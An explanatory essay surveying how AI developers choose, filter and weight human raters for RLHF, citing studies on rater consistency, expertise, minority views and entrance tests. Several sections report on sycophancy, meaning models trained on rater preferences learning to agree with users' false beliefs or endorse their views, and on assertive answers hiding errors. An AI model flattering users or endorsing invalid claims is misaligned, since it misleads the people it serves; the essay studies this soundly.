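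The repeated PRISM items support the same conclusion. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57% gave the rater no real basis for a preference, as with the greeting, and that another 32% allowed several reasonable standards. For example, one rater gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which can seem balanced or evasive. A developer would lose little by ignoring scores for greetings, but much more by dropping every rater who scored a greeting inconsistently.

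Consistent raters can still be biased. Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient, because a rater can apply the same odd interpretation of a question every time. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

Some of the differences between raters may only reflect how they use the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this without dropping anybody. The method models each rater's score as

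score = α × r + β

where r is the reward model's score for the answer, β is how generous the rater is in general, and α is how widely the rater spreads the scores. Estimates of α and β are unreliable for people who have rated little, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters, more strongly where there is less data. Compared with using the same α and β for everyone, this reduced the error in predicting raters' scores by 8.6% on PRISM and 9.7% on PluriHarms. Demographic traits were again nearly useless as a substitute. The only clear effect, of gender on β, explained 1.8% of the variation.

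If the 13-point gap exists because strict raters simply use higher numbers, a correction like this can account for it and still use everyone's judgments. But it almost never changes which of two answers a rater is predicted to score higher, so it can't help with raters who prefer the wrong answer.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided early evidence that raters reward agreement. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They estimated how much each feature raised the probability that raters would prefer an answer. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was among the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped, but no feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

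That analysis did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong, and it is not a mistake to prefer an answthat agrees with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by researchers at Meta, makes this distinction. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it in about 42,000 examples from three datasets. The last column covers invalid claims about moral or personal matters.

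| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is harmless, because the gaps were often largest when the user was right. On valid factual claims, for instance, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

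The last column is more worrying, at least for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models' answers. Its voters clearly favored answers that supported invalid moral or personal claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavored them. Those annotators were recruited in five countries for a project on diverse values, and the study suggests that they may judge more carefully than voters, who may pick whatever they personally like. The conversations and answers also differed between the datasets, so differences between the raters may not fully explain the result. The study recommends more representative pools of raters, and reweighting the data by type of claim so that it doesn't favor agreement when the user needs correcting.

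None of these datasets shows whether competent raters reward agreement less. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing this. For each of 266 misconceptions, they had crowd workers choose between an answer that corrected a user's false belief with an explanation and a persuasive answer that endorsed it, without looking anything up. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

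This pattern suggests that ignorance caused many of the errors, because a preference for kind answers should not depend much on how obscure the fact is. The crowd workers also weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no reason to feel flattered. For misconceptions like these, giving more weight to better-informed raters should reduce the bias. The experiment doesn't show whether this would also work when raters know the truth but the truth might hurt the user's feelings.

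### Assertive and long answers

Raters can be attentive and still make systematic mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, recruited only native English speakers with a 100% approval rating on earlier tasks. As an attention check, they sometimes replaced an answer with one to a different prompt, and raters scored it lower than the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. Yet factual errors affected overall quality scores much less than refusals to answer did.

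In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid these instructions from the raters. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Raters missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer.

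Scores for assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. It is unclear which influenced the other, since good answers may also sound more confident. The researchers knew what they were testing when they made their own labels, which they concede are not strictly unbiased. But better quality does not easily explain the raters' mistakes about cautious answers, because the raters' estimate moved in the opposite direction from the researchers'.

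An attention filter would barely reduce this bias, because nearly everyone passed the check and those who passed still trusted assertive answers too much. Testing whether raters can find factual errors in confident prose would be more likely to help. The researchers found many of the errors that the crowd workers missed, so the bias is not equally strong in everyone.

The effect of length is harder to separate from the effect of tone. In a study cited by Hosking and colleagues, Kabir and colleagues found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. They attributed this to a verbose and chatty style, so it is unclear how much length contributed by itself.

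### Experts compared with lay raters

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares experts with lay raters on emotional support. The study used about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post in its default style, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Compared with the default, the friend responses more often endorsed the user's view of events, for example by agreeing about who was to blame. The therapist responses did so less often and more often suggested another way of seeing the situation.

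The majority of lay raters noticed only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters identified. They also reported endorsement in 14% of the answers that lacked it. Two AI judges agreed with the clinically trained raters much more closely than the lay raters did.

The lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful and desirable, so they neither rewarded nor penalized endorsement here. A reward model trained on their judgments would learn little preference for either style. Giving clinically trained raters more weight could therefore reduce endorsement, if they also prefer the answers that avoid it. The comparison shows that they recognize endorsement better, but they might still choose the warmer answer.

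*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a similar difference between experts and crowd workers. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed this way. This is good evidence that the crowd workers were less reliable, but weaker evidence that they were too generous, because a rater who misjudges a dismissive reply can only err on the generous side.

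*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models decide whether "they" is singular or plural in a sentence. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and those who did not were right 69.0%. Student annotators recruited locally reached 80.8%. Selecting crowd workers by their own description would have reduced the amount of data without making it more accurate. The study suggests that the recruitment platform's category was too vague to pick out people who knew linguistics.

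A test of ability may be a better filter than a self-description. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues gave ten people with university degrees a 20-question test of rational thinking and grouped them by score. The participants then judged whether GPT-4 had answered other reasoning questions correctly, and later judged the same answers again. High scorers gave the same judgment both times in 92% of cases, and low scorers in 45%. One doctoral student in psychology wrote the answer key. High scorers disagreed with it on 8% of judgments and low scorers on 34%.

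Alsagheer and colleagues use "bias deviation" for the rate of disagreement with the key, which includes noise as well as bias. Combining it with the retest gives a rough idea of which is more common. If a rater makes random errors on 34% of yes-or-no judgments, 55% of the judgments (0.66² + 0.34²) should stay the same in the second round. If all the errors come from fixed biases, 100% should stay the same. The low scorers repeated 45% of their judgments, which suggests that their errors were mostly noise. The high scorers repeated 92%, compared with an expected 85% for random errors and 100% for fixed biases, which suggests that some of their few errors recurred.

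The experiment had only ten participants, so none of these figures is precise. The paper also calls the groups legal experts and the general population, which doesn't match its description of the participants. At most, the experiment supports using a reasoning test to remove noisy judgments about reasoning questions. Its tasks didn't involve users with false beliefs or answers that differed in tone, so it provides no evidence that rational raters are less drawn to agreement or assertiveness.

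### Minority views

Filtering raters by agreement may remove people whose judgments are careful but unusual. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labeled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In 42.6% of the disagreements in the test data, they differed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

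Many of these workers seem to have read the post the same way but applied different standards. They also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed at this boundary, the words both workers highlighted made up at least 30% of all the words either highlighted, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. On average, the highlights of workers who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of workers who chose the same one. Inattention would probably have produced less overlap when the labels differed.

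Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on majority labels, another on vote proportions, and a third with a separate output for each of 106 workers. On posts where the workers had disagreed, all three matched the majority label about 70% of the time. The third classifier's answer was the average of its outputs for the individual workers, which may have cancelled out minority views it had learned. The classifier trained on majority labels had the highest average confidence in its errors on hateful-or-offensive posts, at 71%, compared with 50% for the one with separate outputs.

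All three were also 22 to 28 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on unanimous ones. But accuracy in this test meant agreement with the majority label, so a classifier that had learned a minority's standard would have scored lower.

A filter can go further than a majority vote. For example, suppose 70% of raters call a certain kind of post offensive, 30% call it hateful, and all of them apply their own standard without mistakes. Three randomly chosen raters judge each post.

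| Data the developer keeps | Share labeled hateful |
|---|---|
| Every vote | 30% |
| The majority label for each post | 22% |
| Only posts with a unanimous vote | 7% |
| Only raters who side with the majority at least 70% of the time | 0% |

A rater from the smaller group agrees with the majority on 51% of posts, and one from the larger group on 91%. Filtering by agreement therefore removes everyone who considers such posts hateful, which eliminates one of the two standards. Filtering by consistency does no harm in this case, because both groups would score perfectly on a retest.

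With only three raters per post, one dissenting vote isn't enough to identify a minority standard. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that the dissenter in a two-to-one split may have misread the post. HateXplain also lacks demographic information about its workers, so the researchers couldn't check whether dissenters tended to belong to the groups that the posts attacked. Following the same workers across many posts would help, because a different standard should produce the same kind of dissent repeatedly, while misreadings should show no consistent pattern.

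Developers can lose views even when a majority holds them. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged three answers to each prompt, with three people per prompt, and could accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the answers. A developer who trains on a single winner would discard the others. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

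The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more answers with majority support is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some defended a discarded answer on coherent practical or cultural grounds. If the developer had made everyone pick one answer, some participants would have had to vote against an answer they considered acceptable, and those who didn't pick the winning answer would have looked less reliable.

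## How AI developers choose their raters

Developers do much of their reweighting before they collect any data, when they decide whom to hire. An applicant who fails the entrance test has a weight of zero in every comparison, and the dataset doesn't show what that person would have chosen. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two standard ways to screen raters: checking whether they agree with one another, and keeping only those who agree closely with experts. In the best-documented cases, the experts were the developer's own staff.

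### Entrance tests from 2019 to 2023

From the start, OpenAI's researchers found it hard to define a good rater. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave the labeling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. They noted that their questions had no clear right answer, especially when the two texts were similar, and that low agreement made it harder to check the labelers' work.

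Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that raters agreed with the researchers on about 73% of comparisons between summaries. The researchers agreed with one another about as often, except on comparisons they had discussed together, where they agreed about 95% of the time. Using the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' disagreements with the researchers had been independent and equally likely on every comparison, agreement would have risen to about 81%, so the raters probably tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons. Excluding raters with lower agreement did not help.

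For InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI used a more elaborate test. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors using four criteria:

1. The applicant flags the same texts as sensitive as the researchers do.
2. The applicant ranks answers as the researchers do.
3. The applicant writes good answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers score from 1 to 7.
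4. The applicant reports being able to recognize sensitive speech about a range of topics and cultural groups.

The cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two criteria and a score of 6 on the third, but the researchers applied them loosely and made the final choice subjectively. Every criterion except the self-assessment measures the applicant against the researchers' own judgment. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they are "aligning to our preferences".

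The test was mainly meant to find people who notice harmful content, and it didn't produce an unusually uniform group. The raters who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired from the same vendors without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Raters who follow the researchers' instructions closely can also introduce a bias. The trained model hedged too much, sometimes listing several possible answers to a simple question. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned to favor hedging. If they are right, the raters who followed the instructions best had the strongest bias, and a stricter test of compliance would have increased the bias in the data.

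Anthropic deliberately avoided screening raters by agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They looked at the most prolific crowd workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They later measured agreement between workers and researchers at only about 63%.

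Anthropic's researchers hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lighter filtering. But if the errors of 20 people had a correlation of just 0.1, the group would be only as informative as about seven independent raters. The workers were skilled writers, but they still often preferred answers with broken web links, although the instructions told them that lying isn't helpful. The researchers hadn't expected them to check facts. Anthropic did filter individual judgments, leaving out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

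Meta's tests for Llama 2 were the most demanding of the three. According to *Llama 2* (2023), applicants first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing. They then answered 42 questions, including some on sensitive topics and some that involved ranking answers, and had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In a third test, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. Finally, they wrote answers for Meta to assess.

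OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time when judging summaries. Someone who agreed with the team at that rate would have had about a 5% chance of passing Meta's 31-question test, so Meta presumably chose clearer questions. Answers to clear questions show whether raters misunderstand the guidelines, but they show little about how raters decide close cases, where taste has more influence. In Meta's data, the safety reward model predicted the rater's choice 94% of the time when the rater considered one answer significantly better, and 55% when the rater saw almost no difference.

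None of the published criteria for choosing raters mentions a preference for agreement. But at Anthropic and Meta, raters wrote the prompts and then chose between the replies, so any flattery was directed at the person judging it. Lambert reports that researchers still haven't settled whether a different person should do the judging to avoid sycophancy. He also notes that developers often wouldn't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give raters.

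### Specialists and written criteria

Since then, developers have relied more on people with professional knowledge. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 members of the team that helped train its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cites Business Insider. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes an email telling workers that xAI no longer needed most of its generalists. The company said it would immediately begin a tenfold expansion of its team of specialists in fields such as medicine, finance and safety.

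Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that xAI recruited accountants, scientists and comedians in early 2026. By June it had paused this hiring. The team still had hundreds of experts then, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), so the pause may not mean a return to general raters.

Most of xAI's rivals hire through outside firms. One such firm, Mercor, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). The article attributes the demand for professionals to the limits of ordinary ratings, which produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful. A computer can check whether a program runs but not whether a financial analysis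 is good, so developers pay professionals to write detailed grading criteria.

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well models handle conversations about health. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes it as 5,000 conversations graded on 48,562 criteria. The criteria came from 262 physicians in 60 countries and 26 specialties. One part of the test uses 34 shared criteria, validated by several physicians, for critical behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care.

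With written criteria, experts contribute standards for grading answers rather than choices between them. A physician comparing two answers may prefer the warmer one without noticing why, but a criterion requiring the right dose leaves little room for that preference to affect the grade. Other people can also inspect a criterion and object to it. But a mistaken criterion affects every answer graded with it, whereas a careless choice affects only one comparison. And if all the physicians overlook the same thing, no criterion will cover it.

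A specialist's competence is also limited to their field. A banker who can find the mistake in a loan calculation has no special knowledge of how warmly a chatbot should greet people. If the developer gives more weight to the banker's whole judgment, the banker's taste in greetings gains influence along with their knowledge of loans.

### What developers do not disclose

Outsiders can't easily judge how developers currently screen raters. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI judgments in training the latest models is also unknown.

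NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference are the largest recent public sets of human preferences for training models. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who made each judgment, so outsiders can't test screening by comparing its better and worse raters.

Developers also discard some data after they hire raters. In Lambert's example of a contract worth about $500,000, raters deliver weekly batches over six weeks. He expects developers to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones for poor quality. Some of the discarded judgments may be careless, but others may come from raters who haven't yet learned what the developer wants.

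To find out whether screening raters had reduced a bias, an outsider would need the rejected people's judgments on the same comparisons and an independent source of the truth. Ouyang and colleagues came close to collecting such judgments when they hired an unscreened group, but they used that group mainly to test whether the model pleased people who hadn't helped train it.

Workers may know very little too. The Chinese article describes the work of a former journalist, whom it calls Katya, on two Mercor projects. On the first, managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and never explained what the project was for. She could follow written criteria, but she had no way to guess what the designers would want in cases the criteria didn't cover.

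### Three roles for raters

Whether a screen selects the right raters depends on why the developer wants their judgments. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for these judgments, namely extension, evidence and authority. He divides evidence into evidence about facts and evidence about a community's views.

| Role | What raters contribute | Whom the developer should choose |
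|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' judgment, applied to cases they have no time to decide | People who judge as the designers would |
| Evidence about a fact | Knowledge that the designers may lack | People with relevant expertise |
| Evidence about a community's views | A sample or a report of those views | A representative group, or people who know the community well |
| Authority | A decision that the designers accept because of who made it | A random or representative sample of the public |

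Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI chose raters for their agreement with its researchers. He considers Anthropic's 2022 project closer to evidence because Anthropic chose people for their apparent ability to think and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI told raters to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but a rater could judge harmlessness by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why raters often disagree. If so, filtering raters by agreement may remove people who are competently answering a different question.

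The effect of a competence filter depends on the role. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 54 of 100 raters choose answer A over answer B, but only 12 of the 40 who pass the developer's test do. Keeping only those 40 turns a narrow majority for A into a 70% majority for B.

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. Answer A confidently gives a figure that is too high, and answer B gives the correct one. Raters are giving evidence about a fact, and the mistake is concentrated among the less competent, so selecting raters by a test of their knowledge of medicines corrects it. Selecting them by their agreement with the designers would correct it only if the designers knew the right dose. Coyne notes that designers who simply want the answer to be true should choose raters who know the subject over raters who are good at predicting the designers' judgments.

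In a stylistic comparison, both answers give the same information, A in an excited tone and B in a neutral one. The design team prefers a neutral tone, and the test measures raters' agreement with the team. Neither tone is correct, so the filter corrects no error and only gives the team the tone it wants. Coyne thinks this is usually acceptable, because the product belongs to the developer and the public has no claim to decide its tone.

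However, the developer would be wrong to present the result as what people prefer, since most of the original raters chose the excited tone. Coyne calls this misattribution. He worries that a developer could appear to pass responsibility to its raters while keeping control of the result.

Even when raters only apply the designers' judgment, what counts as competence can change with the instructions. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater who always put truth first would have looked more competent in the final evaluation than when producing training data.

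Some expertise in style consists of knowing what other people will like. A comedian may know better than most raters which joke will make an audience laugh, so a developer that wants to amuse its users has good reason to use the comedian's predictions. But this skill doesn't make the comedian's own favorite joke the correct choice.

The same applies to offensiveness, which Coyne regards as a matter of community standards. Members of the community, or people who know it well, are the ones to ask. Katya's second project included judging whether a chatbot had used a suitable tone with people who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Her skill as a writer would help her notice the tone, but not know how those users felt about it.

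A woman once promised her father that she would never put him in a care home. He now has dementia, she is exhausted, and she asks what she should do. Answer A says she should keep her promise, and answer B says she may break it. Coyne thinks either extension or authority may be appropriate for moral comparisons like this one, where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question. The developer can decide for itself and take responsibility, or it can let a representative group decide.

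If the developer chooses to let the group decide, the filter denies 60 people a say and reverses the group's decision. It doesn't matter whether the test measured logic, education or knowledge of medicine, because the 60 were included as members of the public. Under Mill's plural voting, most of them would at least have kept one vote each.

Someone who believes in moral facts could reply that B may be correct and that the 40 are better at recognizing it. This reply is coherent because Coyne's framework allows raters to give evidence about moral facts. But the developer would then need a test of moral competence that doesn't already assume B is right. The best judges might also not be the people with the best qualifications. Coyne draws on the view that people in a situation can often see harms that outsiders miss, which here might favor people who have cared for a parent with dementia. Ouyang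 and colleagues similarly suggest giving more weight to a minority group's raters when a text mainly affects that group.

Current raters seldom have this kind of authority. Coyne argues that raters gain it only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. OpenAI's 40 contractors were not representative and could not overrule the researchers, so rejecting one of them didn't deprive the public of much. The objection is stronger when a developer recruits a sample of the public, describes it as representative, and then drops the people who disagree with the others.

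A representative group of raters still needs some quality control. Someone who clicks without reading hasn't expressed a view, so removing their choices doesn't exclude anyone's opinion. The developer should then recruit a replacement from the same part of the population, or the group will gradually represent people who are good at passing attention checks.

One question can also involve more than one role. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but he thinks the public should decide whether a model should take a position on a politically disputed question.

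### The case for screening

Developers have good reasons to screen raters even for questions with no correct answer. Most of OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT were each judged by only one contractor, because paying several would have cost more, so there were no other votes to correct a careless rater's mistake. When Bai and colleagues tried a wider pool of crowd workers, they found considerably worse data in spot checks, but they did not study the difference systematically.

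A small, carefully chosen team is also easier to work with. OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and revised confusing instructions during the project, which would have been very hard to do with thousands of strangers. Some tasks also require unusual care, such as deciding whether a text insults a group the rater doesn't belong to.

Coyne also argues that a developer that selects raters to extend its own judgment can't easily blame the raters for the result. If its chatbot then gives harmful advice, the public knows whom to hold accountable. This is a strong defence of choosing raters who agree with the developer, provided the developer is open about doing so.

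These reasons support screening for attention, language, relevant knowledge and, in matters of house style, agreement with the developer, but they don't support combining all of these into one score. Suppose an entrance test has 60 factual comparisons and 40 about style. One applicant gets 95% of the factual ones right but agrees with the team on 30% of the style ones, and scores 69% overall. Another gets 80% of the factual ones right and agrees with the team on 90% of the style ones, and scores 84%. A cutoff of 75% would reject the first applicant, who knows more.

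Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing raters differently for each. Meta did part of this for Llama 2, with separate instructions and reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Safe RLHF* (2023) provides some evidence that the separation makes the task clearer. Its crowd workers agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, but on only 62% when they gave a single overall preference. They also agreed with the researchers more often when they judged the two qualities separately. Separate judgments also let a developer give the better-informed applicant more influence over facts but not over style.

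Separate ratings cost more, and the developer still has to decide how much each quality should count when an answer is accurate but unkind. Coyne points out that this raises the same question of whose judgment to use. A single overall rating doesn't avoid the problem, because each rater balances the qualities in their own way and the developer can't see how.
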